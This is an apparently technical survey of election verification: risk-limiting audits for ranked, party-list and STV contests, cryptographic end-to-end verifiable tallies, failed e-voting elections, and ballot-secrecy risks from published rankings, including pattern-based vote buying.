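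Auditors must then show that each accepted lead is larger than the discarded one. To compare A's lead over B with D's lead over A, they score a ballot 1 if it ranks A above both B and D, ½ if it ranks A above only one of them, and 0 if it ranks A above neither. The average score is above ½ exactly when A's lead over B is larger. SHANGRLA can therefore compare two leads in the same way it compares two candidates.

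Blom and colleagues found nine sets of ballots without a Condorcet winner. In six of them, a Ranked Pairs result could be audited without a full count. For instant runoff, RAIRE found such an audit in only two, and in six it was still searching after 24 hours. The evidence is limited because five of the nine were small datasets in which the researchers had copied each ballot 1,000 times.

Other pairwise rules are harder to audit when there is a cycle. The direct approach to Kemeny's rule needs an assertion against every ranking that puts someone other than the reported winner first, and with 13 candidates there are more than 5 billion of those. Schulze and Copeland don't fit the framework as it stands, because their winners depend on further reasoning about who beats whom. Under Copeland, auditors could confirm every head-to-head result, but a near-tie between two candidates with no chance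 of winning would then force a full hand count. All of these rules are summable, so short precinct tables don't guarantee an easy audit.

Auditors may be able to do without assertions. *Doing More With Less* (2025) proposes mismatch-based audits, which check whether sampled records match the paper ballots. For example, if a wrong winner would require at least 500 incorrect records, auditors can test whether there are that many mismatches without determining whom each one helped. They still need a reliable lower limit on the margin, which is the difficult part for an instant runoff.

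### What the lack of a short table costs

Auditors may be able to confirm the outcome of an instant runoff from a few hundred ballots even if it is not summable. This is because they only need to check a short list of claims about the election that took place, while summability requires a short table that works whatever happens in other precincts.

The vote totals behind those claims can be added across precincts. In the 111-ballot election, each precinct could report eight numbers, the two vote totals for each of the four assertions, and their sums would prove that *a* won. Blom and colleagues suggest using totals of this kind to audit San Francisco's polling-place ballots in batches. But nobody can choose which eight numbers to report until the full rankings are in one place, and different votes in other precincts could make those numbers useless.

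Officials have to collect complete rankings before they can choose efficient assertions, or use AWAIRE and accept larger samples. Observers have to check that the assertions imply that the reported winner won, which is trivial in a plurality race. The sample size also depends on the closest elimination that matters, which may be well before the last round. Compared with a plurality audit, an audit of a correct result is more likely to end in a full hand count.

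The audit also doesn't let voters work out the winner on election night from figures posted at the polling places, as a summable rule does. To repeat the audit's test, an outsider needs to see the sampled ballots, and election officials control access to them.

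## Auditing proportional results

A proportional election fills several seats, so its outcome is a list of winners. An audit has to rule out every other list. Under party-list rules, this is little harder than auditing a plurality election. For the single transferable vote (STV), researchers had no method until 2021, and they still have none for the largest contests.

### D'Hondt seats as comparisons

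In a simple party-list election, each voter picks a party, and the counting rule turns party totals into seats. The D'Hondt rule, common in Europe, divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives a party one seat for each of its numbers that is among the largest in the resulting table, up to the number of seats available. Suppose 100,000 voters fill five seats. The winning numbers are in bold.

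| Party | Votes ÷ 1 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **52,000** | **26,000** | **17,333** | 13,000 |
| Blue | **33,000** | **16,500** | 11,000 | 8,250 |
| Green | 15,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 3,750 |

Red gets three seats, Blue two and Green none. This allocation is correct if each party's smallest winning number is larger than every other party's largest losing number. Checking this takes four comparisons here.

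| Comparison | Numbers | Ballots that must change to make a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Red ÷ 3 against Blue ÷ 3 | 17,333 and 11,000 | 9,500 |
| Red ÷ 3 against Green ÷ 1 | 17,333 and 15,000 | 1,750 |
| Blue ÷ 2 against Red ÷ 4 | 16,500 and 13,000 | 4,667 |
| **Blue ÷ 2 against Green ÷ 1 (tightest)** | 16,500 and 15,000 | 1,000 |

Each comparison becomes the usual assertion that the average ballot score is above 0.5. In the closest comparison, a Blue ballot scores 0.75, a Red ballot 0.5 and a Green ballot 0, and the average is 0.5075. Green could take Blue's second seat only if at least 1,000 of the 100,000 records were wrong, so a sample of about 300 ballots is enough at a 5% risk limit if every ballot matches its record.

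Philip Stark and Vanessa Teague developed audits for D'Hondt elections in 2014, and *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* restates them as assertions. If any assertion is false, the seat allocation is wrong. A false assertion therefore cannot stall a D'Hondt audit when the result is right, though it can stall an instant-runoff audit. Auditors can treat the Sainte-Laguë rule, which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, the same way as D'Hondt.

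### Largest remainders and the last seat

Hamilton's rule, also called largest remainders, first works out each party's exact share of the seats. With the same votes, Red is due 2.6 seats, Blue 1.65 and Green 0.75. Red gets two whole seats and Blue one. The two remaining seats go to the parties with the largest fractions, Green with 0.75 and Blue with 0.65. The result is two seats each for Red and Blue and one for Green.

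Auditors now compare differences between vote shares, using a kind of assertion that *Auditing Hamiltonian Elections* (2021) introduced. If parties *A* and *B* won *a* and *b* of the *S* seats, *A*'s share of the vote must exceed *B*'s share plus (*a* − *b* − 1)/*S*. For Blue and Red, that means 33% must exceed 52% − 20%, or 32%. Changing only 500 ballots would produce a tie, so confirming all five seats requires checking about 600 ballots.

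Confirming only the whole seats is far easier. Red is guaranteed two seats if it has over 40% of the vote, and Blue is guaranteed one if it has over 20%. An audit can confirm both with about two dozen matching ballots, which settles three of the five seats.

Real elections show the same gap. The 2021 paper on party lists simulated audits of 21 local elections in the German state of Hesse, with a 5% risk limit and no errors in the records. The median sample needed to confirm the whole seats was 39 ballots, compared with 7,844 for all the seats. In the district of Limburg-Weilburg, two parties' remainders differed by only 62 votes (24,267 and 24,205). A ballot there can hold up to 71 votes, so one misread ballot could move a seat, and any audit would require a full hand count. Hesse's voters can also choose individual candidates, but the simulations left out the contests between candidates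 of the same party, some of which were decided by one vote.

### Why STV is harder

Suppose 299 voters fill two seats by STV. The quota is a third of the ballots, rounded down, plus one, or 100 votes.

| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ash | Birch |
| 25 | Ash | blank |
| 82 | Birch | blank |
| 92 | Cedar | blank |

Ash has 125 votes and takes a seat with a surplus of 25. Under the version used in Scotland and the United States, all of Ash's ballots then transfer at a reduced value. This transfer value is the surplus divided by the tally, or 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2. The 100 ballots that list Birch next add 20 votes to Birch's 82, and the other 25 are exhausted. Birch reaches 102 and takes the second seat.

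Now suppose the scanner misread six of the 25 ballots with only Ash marked, and those six were really for Cedar. Correcting them reduces Ash's surplus to 19 and the transfer value to about 0.16. Birch finishes with 97.97 votes and Cedar with 98, so Cedar wins the seat. Birch isn't marked on any of the six ballots, but correcting them lowers the value of 100 other ballots, which reduces Birch's total by about four votes. In a longer count, a ballot that helps elect two people has its value cut twice, so an early error can carry through several rounds.

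The order in which candidates are elected and eliminated matters too. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) describes a three-seat contest in Perth and Kinross, Scotland, in 2012. The quota was 923, and Henry Anderson took a seat with 923.37 votes. Andrew Dundas was eliminated next. Ballots worth 39.51 votes listed Anderson as their next choice and nobody after him, so they expired because Anderson had already won. Wilma Lumsden, from Anderson's party, then finished 14.19 votes behind Alan Jack, who took the last seat.

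With one vote fewer, Anderson would not yet have been elected when Dundas was eliminated, and would have received some of Dundas's ballots. Anderson's surplus would then have been larger, and much of it would have gone to Lumsden, who would have beaten Jack. Because one ballot decided the seat, any audit would have to become a full hand count.

### The first audits, for two seats

Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2021), in *A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, avoid retracing the count. They compare the lowest tally a winner could have with the highest tally a loser could have, using four kinds of assertion:

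- A candidate has a quota of first choices.
- A winner's transfer value is below a stated limit.
- Candidate *x* cannot drop out before *y*, as in an instant-runoff audit.
- Candidate *x* never loses to *y*, assuming that certain other candidates win. A ballot that starts with one of those winners can reach *y* only at a reduced value, and *x* can count ballots from candidates who must already have dropped out.

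With two seats, a transfer value can't be above 2/3, because even a candidate with every vote keeps a quota of one third. If a candidate has a quota of first choices, auditors can use a lower limit and test it on the sample. A limit close to the reported transfer value lowers the losers' maximum possible tallies but takes more ballots to confirm. The program tries several limits and keeps the one that needs the smallest sample.

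The method worked on all four real two-seat contests tested, the 2016 and 2019 Senate elections in Australia's two territories. The other tests used single-winner contests from the United States and New South Wales, recounted as if they had filled two seats. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when at least one candidate had a quota of first choices, the method succeeded in 84 of 92 contests from New South Wales and 17 of 23 from the United States. When no candidate had a quota, it usually failed, succeeding in only one of the five such contests listed. These recounts are a lenient test, since parties competing for two seats would probably have run more candidates.

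The original method also fails on the 299 ballots above. It sets an upper limit on Ash's transfer value but no lower limit, so it counts none of Ash's ballots for Birch. That leaves Birch with 82 votes against Cedar's 92. The 2024 paper adds an assertion that the transfer value is above some minimum. If the sample shows that Ash has at least 118 first choices, the transfer value must be over 0.15, which gives Birch at least 97 votes.

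A two-seat election in Minneapolis in 2021 shows the trade-off. The first winner's actual transfer value was 0.28.

| Minimum transfer value assumed | Ballots to confirm the minimum | Ballots to confirm the second winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 402 |
| 0.14 | 59 | 247 |
| 0.19 | 87 | 217 |
| 0.24 | 184 | 194 |

The same ballots test both claims, so the audit needs only the larger number in each row, and the last row requires the fewest ballots. The change raised the successes to 88 of 92 and 20 of 23. Auditing the four Senate contests at a 10% risk limit would take 58 to 98 ballots, down from 58 to 131.

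### More seats

In *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on 513 Scottish council contests in which at least one candidate had a quota of first choices. They used a 5% risk limit and gave up on any assertion that needed more than 2,500 ballots.

| Winners the audit could confirm | 252 three-seat contests | 261 four-seat contests |
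|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 32% |
| All but one | 29% | 30% |
| At least one, but fewer than that | 11% | 36% |
| None | 2% | 2% |

Confirming every winner took an average of 379 ballots in three-seat contests and 635 in four-seat contests. These contests averaged just under 5,500 ballots, so auditors could read nearly half of them before reaching the cap of 2,500.

Mismatch-based audits need a lower limit on the margin but no assertions. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) improves the search for that limit. For the Australian Capital Territory's 2016 Senate election, the older algorithm could prove only that at least 343 of 254,767 ballots would have to change to alter the result. The new one raises this limit to 9,162, which cuts the sample from about 2,200 ballots to 83 at a 5% risk limit if the audit finds no mismatches. For the territory's 2022 election,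 though, the new algorithm's limit is only 319 ballots, while the smallest change known to alter the result is 11,078.

Heitzmann's method draws a graph of the orders in which candidates could plausibly win or drop out, all ending with the reported winners. The audit then tests whether the true count could leave the graph. It could confirm 675 of 881 Scottish contests by sampling at most 30% of the ballots, even with errors in 2% of the records. For Portland, Oregon's four council districts in 2024, the samples ranged from 311 to 2,839 ballots. (*STV Audit Graphs* (2026) uses such graphs to measure how stable a result is.)

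There are two reasons for caution. Heitzmann recounted every contest under Meek's version of STV, which keeps recalculating transfer values after a candidate wins. None of these places used Meek's version, which elects Lumsden instead of Jack in the Perth and Kinross contest. The test also relies on approximate confidence intervals, so its 5% limit is less secure than one based on Ville's inequality.

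None of these methods scales to a normal Senate election in an Australian state, which fills six seats and, in the larger states, involves over 100 candidates and millions of ballots.

### What Australia checks instead

Australia scans its Senate ballots, and a person then enters every preference again without seeing the scanned data. Staff resolve any differences, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Central Senate Scrutiny*. In 2022 the commission also hired an independent auditor to compare the data with the paper ballots. It repeated the check in 2025, and EY's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025) reports on the work.

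The Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement* (2025) says the sampling is meant to provide assurance that the electronic data match the preferences on paper. The national statistics bureau chose sample sizes for 95% confidence. Under the commission's *Methodology for the Ballot Paper Assurance Sampling Process* (2025), the auditor reports the sample's error rate and a range for the true error rate, both for each state and territory and nationally.

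These checks measure how accurate the ballot data are, but they don't confirm who won, because an error rate that is harmless in one contest could change the winner in another. The 95% figure is the confidence level for the estimated error rate, not a 5% risk limit, and the published method has no rule for expanding the sample to a full hand count.

The commission has asked for help with this gap. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *ABS advice to AEC impact of assumed exception rate 2025* (2025) covers how to calculate the chance that a given error rate altered a Senate result. Unlike a risk-limiting audit, any such calculation has to assume something about which candidates the errors favor. Random misreadings mostly cancel out, but someone tampering with the data would aim at the closest elimination.

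In some contests, the existing sample could provide more evidence about the winners. For the Australian Capital Territory in 2025, Blom and colleagues calculate that at least 16,722 of 293,474 ballots, or 5.7%, would have to change to elect anyone else. If the sample showed with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.7% of the territory's records were wrong, it would confirm both winners. The 2022 limit of 319 ballots is only 0.11%, so an error rate of a few per thousand would leave that result unconfirmed. These margins were calculated under the Scottish and American transfer rule, so they would need to be recalculated under the Senate's slightly different one. Because the sampling runs throughout the count, officials would also have to show that nobody changed the data after the auditor checked it.

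### Confirming some seats and not others

Unlike an audit of a single-winner contest, an audit of a contest for several seats can confirm some winners and leave others open. In the Australian Capital Territory's 2022 election, the 2024 method needed an estimated 420 ballots to show that Katy Gallagher had won a seat. It could not confirm David Pocock, the other reported winner, who remained one of four possible winners of the second seat.

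The practical reason for stopping there is that checking a few hundred ballots can confirm most of the seats, while the alternative may be to check nothing or to count everything by hand. Officials can recount 5,500 ballots in a Scottish ward, but New South Wales had over five million in 2025.

The seats a partial audit leaves unconfirmed tend to be the closest ones, where errors are most likely to have changed the winner. One of these seats can also decide who controls a council. A partial audit is better than an error rate alone because it shows which winners the ballots support. But it meets the standard of evidence-based elections only for those winners, so officials should say publicly which seats remain unconfirmed.

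Auditors should also choose which seats to confirm before drawing the sample, and stop the audit only when the ballots confirm all of them. The chance of endorsing a list that includes a wrong winner is then at most 5%. If they instead announce whichever seats pass, each wrong winner has up to a 5% chance of being endorsed, and with several wrong winners the chance of endorsing at least one can exceed 5%.

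## Verifiable tallies of encrypted ballots

A sampling audit needs paper ballots, and officials have to keep them safe until the audit ends. An end-to-end verifiable voting system instead publishes every vote in encrypted form, with a mathematical proof that the announced result follows from those votes. Anyone can check the proof on their own computer. Bernhard and colleagues point out that this evidence doesn't depend on the software, the hardware, the election staff or the vendors. The proof takes fairly little computation for summable rules and much more for instant-runoff voting and STV.

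### Three checks

*End-to-end verifiability* (2015) describes three checks:

- Cast as intended: the voter gets convincing evidence that the encrypted vote contains her choice.
- Recorded as cast: the voter, or someone she asks, finds exactly that encrypted vote on a public list.
- Tallied as recorded: anyone can confirm that the tally includes every vote on the list, without learning how any person voted.

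Checking that a vote was cast as intended is the hardest part, because the voter's device does the encrypting and may be faulty or hacked. The voter gets a receipt that lets her find her vote on the list. The receipt has to convince her that it matches her choice without revealing that choice to a vote buyer, which *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) notes is difficult.

A common solution is a challenge devised by the cryptographer Josh Benaloh. The device encrypts the vote and shows a short code that commits it to that encryption. The voter then either casts the ballot or challenges it. If she challenges it, the device reveals the random number it used, and she can check the encryption by repeating it on another computer. The challenged ballot isn't counted, because she could use the random number to prove to a vote buyer what it contains, so she starts again with a new one.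 The device has to show the code before she chooses, so it can't encrypt the wrong vote only on ballots that nobody challenges.

### Adding votes without decrypting them

Homomorphic tallying combines encrypted votes into an encrypted total, and officials decrypt only the total. Many systems use ElGamal encryption, which works with remainders after division by a prime number. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, but 23 is enough to show the method.

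The secret key is a number, here 6. The public key is 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. To encrypt a vote *v*, which is 1 for Ash or 0 for Birch, the device picks a random number *r* and posts the pair

(2^*r*, 2^*v* × 18^*r*),

with both numbers reduced to their remainders.

| Voter | Vote *v* | Random number *r* | Posted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | (8, 3) |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | (16, 4) |
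| 3 | 1 | 9 | (6, 1) |
| All three multiplied together | | | (9, 12) |

Anyone can multiply the pairs. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the result is an encryption of 1 + 0 + 1. To decrypt it, the holder of the key raises 9 to the sixth power, which leaves 3, and divides 12 by 3 to get 4. Since 4 is 2², Ash has two votes. A program can find the exponent by trying every possible total, because a total can't exceed the number of voters. Finding the exponent would be infeasible if it could be any number with hundreds of digits.

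An official who held the whole key could decrypt individual ballots too, so systems divide it among several trustees. Suppose three trustees hold shares of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the key, 6. They publish 9¹, 9² and 9³, which leave remainders of 9, 12 and 16, and the product of these leaves 3, as before. Nobody has to put the whole key together. Each trustee also proves that they used the right share, so even if all the trustees conspired, they couldn't announce a false total without detection.

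### Proving that a ballot is valid

A dishonest voter could encrypt 50 votes for Ash instead of one, and nobody would see it. Every ballot therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Kudelski Security's *It’s not the voting that’s democracy; it’s the counting* (2018) explains a basic version. To prove that she knows the secret *x* behind a public number *y* = *g*^*x*, a prover picks a random number *k* and sends *g*^*k*. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*, and the prover answers with *s* = *k* + *cx*. The verifier then checks that

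*g*^*s* = *g*^*k* × *y*^*c*.

The answer reveals nothing about *x*, because the random *k* hides it. Someone who doesn't know *x* would have to guess the challenge in advance to prepare an answer. In an election, the device computes the challenge as a hash of the ballot and its opening message, so it can post the proof for anyone to check later.

To show that a ballot contains either 0 or 1, the device runs two such proofs side by side, one for each possibility. The hash fixes only the sum of the two challenges, so the device can choose the challenge for the false statement ahead of time and fake that proof. That choice determines the other challenge, which the device must answer honestly. An observer can't tell which proof is fake. A device that had encrypted 50 would have to fake both, which it can't do. In a plurality race with several candidates, each ballot has one encrypted number per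 candidate and another proof that the numbers add up to 1. Approval voting doesn't need that extra proof.

### The link with summability

Homomorphic tallying suits summable rules because the encrypted tables can be added up like precinct reports. The voter's device encrypts the short table for her ballot, and the public adds up these encrypted tables. With ten candidates, each ballot needs 10 encrypted numbers for plurality and 90 for a pairwise matrix.

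An instant runoff would need 5,110 encrypted numbers per ballot, each with a proof. But the table for a four-candidate race like Alaska's has only 28 entries, so homomorphic addition alone would be practical there.

Pairwise ballots are harder to validate than plurality ballots, because a matrix of zeros and ones may not describe a possible ranking. Thomas Haines, Dirk Pattinson and Mukesh Tiwari solved this for the Schulze rule in 2019. Their method puts the candidates on each encrypted ballot in a secret random order, proves that nothing else has changed, and decrypts the reordered copy. Observers can then check whether the ballot is a valid ranking without learning where it ranks any candidate. The method adds up the original encrypted matrices of the valid ballots and decrypts only the total, from which anyone can find the Schulze winner with ordinary arithmetic.

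### Shuffling the ballots instead

A mix-net shuffles encrypted ballots before they are decrypted, like shaking a ballot box before opening it. A server re-encrypts each ballot so that it looks different, then puts the ballots in a secret random order. Several servers do this in turn, and then the trustees decrypt the final list one ballot at a time.

Re-encryption means multiplying by an encryption of zero. For example, (9, 3) is an encryption of zero, made with *r* = 5. Multiplying Voter 1's pair, (8, 3), by (9, 3) gives (3, 9), which still contains one vote for Ash. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can match the new pair to the old one without the random number or the key. Each server proves that its output contains the same votes as its input, without revealing the order. Nobody can link a decrypted ballot to its voter as long as at least one server keeps its order secret and the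 trustees never decrypt the original list.

Mix-nets work with any counting rule because they produce a list of ordinary ballots that the public can count. But they reveal every ranking in full, and a long ranking can be distinctive enough to identify its voter.

### Counting rankings that stay encrypted

ElGamal encryption lets talliers add encrypted numbers but not multiply two of them together. An instant runoff needs multiplication, because a ballot counts for its second choice only if its first choice has been eliminated and its second choice has not.

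Benaloh, Moran and colleagues (2009), in *Shuffle-Sum*, avoid the problem by shuffling the columns within each ballot. A Cedar-Birch-Ash ballot starts as three columns with encrypted ranks: Ash 3, Birch 2, Cedar 1. The protocol works as follows:

1. The trustees encrypt the names, shuffle the columns and decrypt the ranks. Everyone can now see which column is ranked first, but not whose it is.
2. They attach an encrypted 1 to that column and an encrypted 0 to the others.
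3. They encrypt the ranks again, reshuffle the columns and decrypt the names.

Cedar's column now contains an encrypted 1 and the others an encrypted 0, but outsiders can't tell which column has the 1. Adding up each candidate's numbers across all ballots gives the first-choice totals. ElGamal also allows an encrypted number to be multiplied by a public one, so under STV the protocol can reduce the value of an elected candidate's ballots without revealing which ballots they are.

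A variant called Table-Sum stores a pairwise matrix for each ballot, with −1 in the cell for *i* and *j* if the voter prefers *i* to *j*. To eliminate Birch, the program adds Birch's row to the ranks. On the Cedar-Birch-Ash ballot, this moves Ash from third to second and leaves Cedar first. The separate matrices are enough to settle an instant runoff because each contains a voter's whole ranking. Summing them over all voters would lose the rankings that the count needs.

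Ramchen and Teague, who helped design Shuffle-Sum, later worked with Culnane and Pereira on a protocol for instant runoffs that doesn't use a mix-net. Its encryption allows any number of additions and one multiplication. The trustees then jointly convert the results into a form that allows another multiplication, without seeing the votes.

| Protocol | Election | Time | What the times leave out |
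|---|---|---|---|
| Table-Sum, with running totals hidden | Victorian state election, about 3 million voters | About 10,000 hours on one home computer | Extrapolated from a test on some of the votes |
| Instant-runoff protocol | New South Wales district, 5 candidates, 1 elimination | 2 hours | Proofs that the conversions were correct |
| Instant-runoff protocol | New South Wales district, 6 candidates, 4 eliminations | 15 hours | Proofs that the conversions were correct |

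Each New South Wales district had over 40,000 ballots. Both tests used a single authority instead of several trustees. The Victorian proof would take up about 400 gigabytes, but voters could choose to download only the part for their own polling place. Benaloh and colleagues estimated that five servers could do the work in about 500 hours, and considered this acceptable because entering the ballots already took weeks. They based their estimate on a laptop processor from the 2000s, so the same count would be much faster today.

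### Publishing only the winner

Shuffle-Sum and the instant-runoff protocol normally publish each candidate's total in every round. These totals sometimes show that nobody cast a particular ranking, which can help someone trying to coerce voters. Shuffle-Sum has a slower version that proves who should be elected or eliminated without revealing the totals.

Hertel, Huber and colleagues (2021) call a system partially tally-hiding if it conceals individual votes but reveals, for example, who lost in each round. They extended an existing system, Ordinos, to count Borda, pairwise and instant-runoff elections while revealing only the final result. In such systems, the trustees carry out the whole count on encrypted data, so they don't learn the totals either.

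Huber, Kuesters and colleagues, in *Kryvos*, accept less secrecy to make the proofs more practical. The authorities see the full tally, as they do in many ordinary elections, but publish only the result and a proof that it is correct. This protects voters' privacy from outsiders and spares losing candidates an embarrassing total. But voters who want to know the margin or look for odd local results lose information that precinct tapes would have given them.

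### Systems in use

Helios, a free web-based system created by the software engineer Ben Adida, is a well-known example. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium used it to elect its president in 2009. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) also uses it. IACR (2022) reported 645 votes in its 2022 election, gave each candidate's total and linked to the data for checking the totals. Members could support more than one of the six candidates for director, so each choice was a separate yes-or-no vote, which is easy to count with homomorphic addition.

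A dishonest Helios server could add ballots for people who didn't vote. In Belenios, which French researchers developed from Helios, a separate registrar gives each voter a signing credential, so the server can't add a valid ballot unless it obtains an unused credential. Belenios uses homomorphic addition for simple questions and a mix-net for rankings.

ElectionGuard, a free toolkit that Microsoft released in 2019, adds encrypted records and tracking codes to polling-place equipment. Voters in Fulton, Wisconsin, first used it in a public election in February 2020. The official count still relied on paper ballots, which officials could recount if the cryptographic check failed.

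In its 2014 election, the Australian state of Victoria used a system called vVote at some supervised voting sites, including one in London. Each voter got a printed list of candidates in random order, ranked them on a tablet, and received a receipt showing the rankings without the names. Once the list was destroyed, the voter could keep the receipt without revealing the vote. According to *vVote* (2014), the electoral commission chose this design over a plain ballot-marking machine because it could send votes from distant sites with evidence that they were correct. A mix-net then produced a verified list of votes. Officials combined this list with far more numerous paper ballots, which were counted without such proof, so nobody could verify the overall election result.

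### Two elections that nobody could count

The IACR's 2025 election had three trustees, and Helios needed all three parts of the key to decrypt the totals. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. The association's statement, reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The encrypted votes were intact and public, but nobody could decrypt the totals. In the earlier example with the prime 23, the same loss would mean that the trustee with share 3 could not supply the 16. Nobody can guess the missing number when the numbers are as large as those used in real elections.

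The association voted again from November 21 to December 20 with the same candidates and list of voters, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the new result. One way to arrange this is to encode the key in the position of a straight line and give each trustee one point on it, since any two points determine the line but a single point reveals nothing about the key.

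If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a share, a system that needs all three shares fails about 6% of the time, and one that needs any two fails about 0.1% of the time. But two trustees can then conspire to read individual votes. They still couldn't fake the result, so needing only two shares is better for most elections.

Backup shares don't help if every key fails. According to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026), this happened in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt in the national votes of March 8, 2026, and officials could not count 2,048 electronic votes. About 10,300 Swiss citizens abroad could have voted electronically. Swissinfo also reported that prosecutors had an initial suspicion of electoral fraud and that the canton had suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026.

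### What proofs and paper audits assume

| | Risk-limiting audit | Verifiable encrypted tally |
|---|---|---|
| What voters must do | Check their paper ballots | Test their devices and look up their votes |
| What must stay intact | The paper, until the audit ends | A public list that looks the same to everyone |
| What a successful check shows | The reported winner won, with a limited chance of missing a wrong outcome | The exact totals follow from the listed votes |
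| What keeps votes secret | Nobody can link a ballot to its voter | Too few trustees conspire, and nobody breaks the encryption |
| What happens if the check fails | A full hand count | Possibly a new election, if there is no paper |

Encryption reduces the custody problem. Officials can't quietly replace a vote after posting it, because the voter has a receipt and other people have copies of the list. With paper, a voter can't tell whether her ballot is still in the box. But neither method shows that only eligible people voted.

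The proofs also have to be sound. In 2019, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the mix-net in a Swiss Post system during its public testing and found that an insider could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed the checks. They were able to find the flaw because the code had been published. Running the official checking program would not have revealed it.

### Objections to voting over the internet

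Verifiable systems can run in polling places, as ElectionGuard and vVote did. The strongest objections are to people voting from home on their own devices. In 2018, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised against returning marked ballots over the internet. Other countries are expanding the practice. In Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election, 312,181 people voted online, 51.2% of all who voted, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). Five Swiss cantons want to extend their trials despite the failure in Basel, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026), and Geneva wants to resume online voting with Swiss Post's system.

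Critics worry most about malicious software on voters' devices, which supporters say voters can catch. Estonians can check their votes with an app up to three times within 15 minutes of voting. If malware altered 1,000 votes and 1% of voters checked theirs, about ten of them should notice, and the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 23,000. But as with ballot-marking devices, those ten people can't prove that the machine erred, and here there may be no paper ballots. Estonia will also allow voting by phone in 2027, and a checking app on the same phone is a poor safeguard if malware controls the phone.

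Voting from home also lets a relative or an employer watch. Estonia lets people replace an online vote with a later one, but this helps only if the person pressuring them can't control them until voting ends. Supporters of online voting add that postal voting has the same problem. That defense is fair where people would otherwise vote by post, as many citizens abroad would, but not where they would otherwise use a private booth.

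Another objection is that few voters can follow the mathematics. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special expertise. Defenders of cryptographic voting reply that each party can hire its own experts and write its own checking program, and that one honest checker is enough to expose a false tally. This is a good answer for the tally, but voters still have to trust someone else's explanation of why the proof is convincing. An observer at a paper audit only has to read ballots, although calculating how many to read also takes some mathematics.

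Anyone can copy the encrypted votes and keep them for decades. A large enough quantum computer could then break ElGamal and reveal how people voted. Researchers have designed systems that should resist such computers, and others whose public records would reveal nothing about individual votes even to someone with unlimited computing power. Neither kind of system can protect ElGamal ballots that people have already copied.

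## Ballot secrecy when full rankings are published

The easiest way to let outsiders check an instant runoff is to publish every voter's ranking, but this can weaken the secret ballot. Ballot secrecy means, among other things, that a voter can't prove how she voted, and a published ranking can let her prove it. If very few people voted in the same place and by the same method as she did, the records may also reveal her vote without her help.

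### A ranking as a signature

Ten candidates can be fully ranked in 3,628,800 ways. If voters may rank at most five, 36,100 different ballots are still possible, and 3,610 of them put any given candidate first. A precinct often has fewer than 3,610 voters, so most of the possible rankings never appear in its records.

Someone buying votes for Ash could tell each seller to rank Ash first and the minor candidates in a particular order, different for each seller. When the records are published, the buyer looks for each order. If an order appears, its seller probably cast that ballot, and if not, the seller certainly didn't. An employer or relative making threats could check in the same way.

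Williams, Baltz and Stewart (2024), in *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections*, point out that this signature does the buyer almost no harm in an instant runoff, because the lower rankings count only if Ash is eliminated. Under the Borda count, the lower rankings would give points to Ash's rivals.

Ordinary ballots with many contests have a similar weakness, called pattern voting. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an 18-contest ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, which a voter could fill in over 589,000 ways even when voting in every contest. But on such ballots, the signature uses up votes in contests that the buyer may also care about.

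Williams and colleagues calculated how well the scheme would have worked in Oakland's 2022 mayoral election, which had ten candidates and about 125,000 voters. They assumed that the city published every ranking, including any skipped places, and that a buyer wanted 1,500 votes, each with a ranking that no other voter's ballot happened to match.

| Places on the ballot | Possible ballots | Votes to buy |
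|---|---|---|
| 5 (the actual limit) | 63,590 | 10,710 |
| 10 | 234,662,230 | 1,501 |

The calculation assumes that voters are equally likely to cast each possible ballot. Real voters favor a few popular rankings and leave more of the other rankings unused, so the scheme is easier than the calculation suggests. The figures also treat the whole city as one group. If the records named precincts of 500 voters each, the same method would give about 1,512 votes to buy with only five places on the ballot.

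In most real elections the scheme would work poorly. For 36 instant-runoff elections to public office, Williams and colleagues estimate that voters would use a median of almost 98% of the possible rankings. San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election, which had six candidates and very detailed records, was more vulnerable. When the researchers simulated a vote buyer there, over 95% of the randomly chosen rankings matched no real ballot.

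They found no evidence that anyone has bought votes this way in an instant runoff. The nearest cases are an old report that something similar may have happened in Italian villages, and a voter in Aspen, Colorado, who picked out his own ballot in the published data. He also worked out how some other people had voted by combining this with other security problems.

### Voters in very small groups

Others can learn how someone voted without that person's cooperation. In almost every US state, the list of who voted is public. A cast vote record has no name on it, but it usually shows the precinct, the ballot style (the set of contests on the ballot) and whether the person voted by mail or in person. If only one voter fits that description, anyone can match the name to the ballot. If several do and they all voted the same way, their votes are exposed too.

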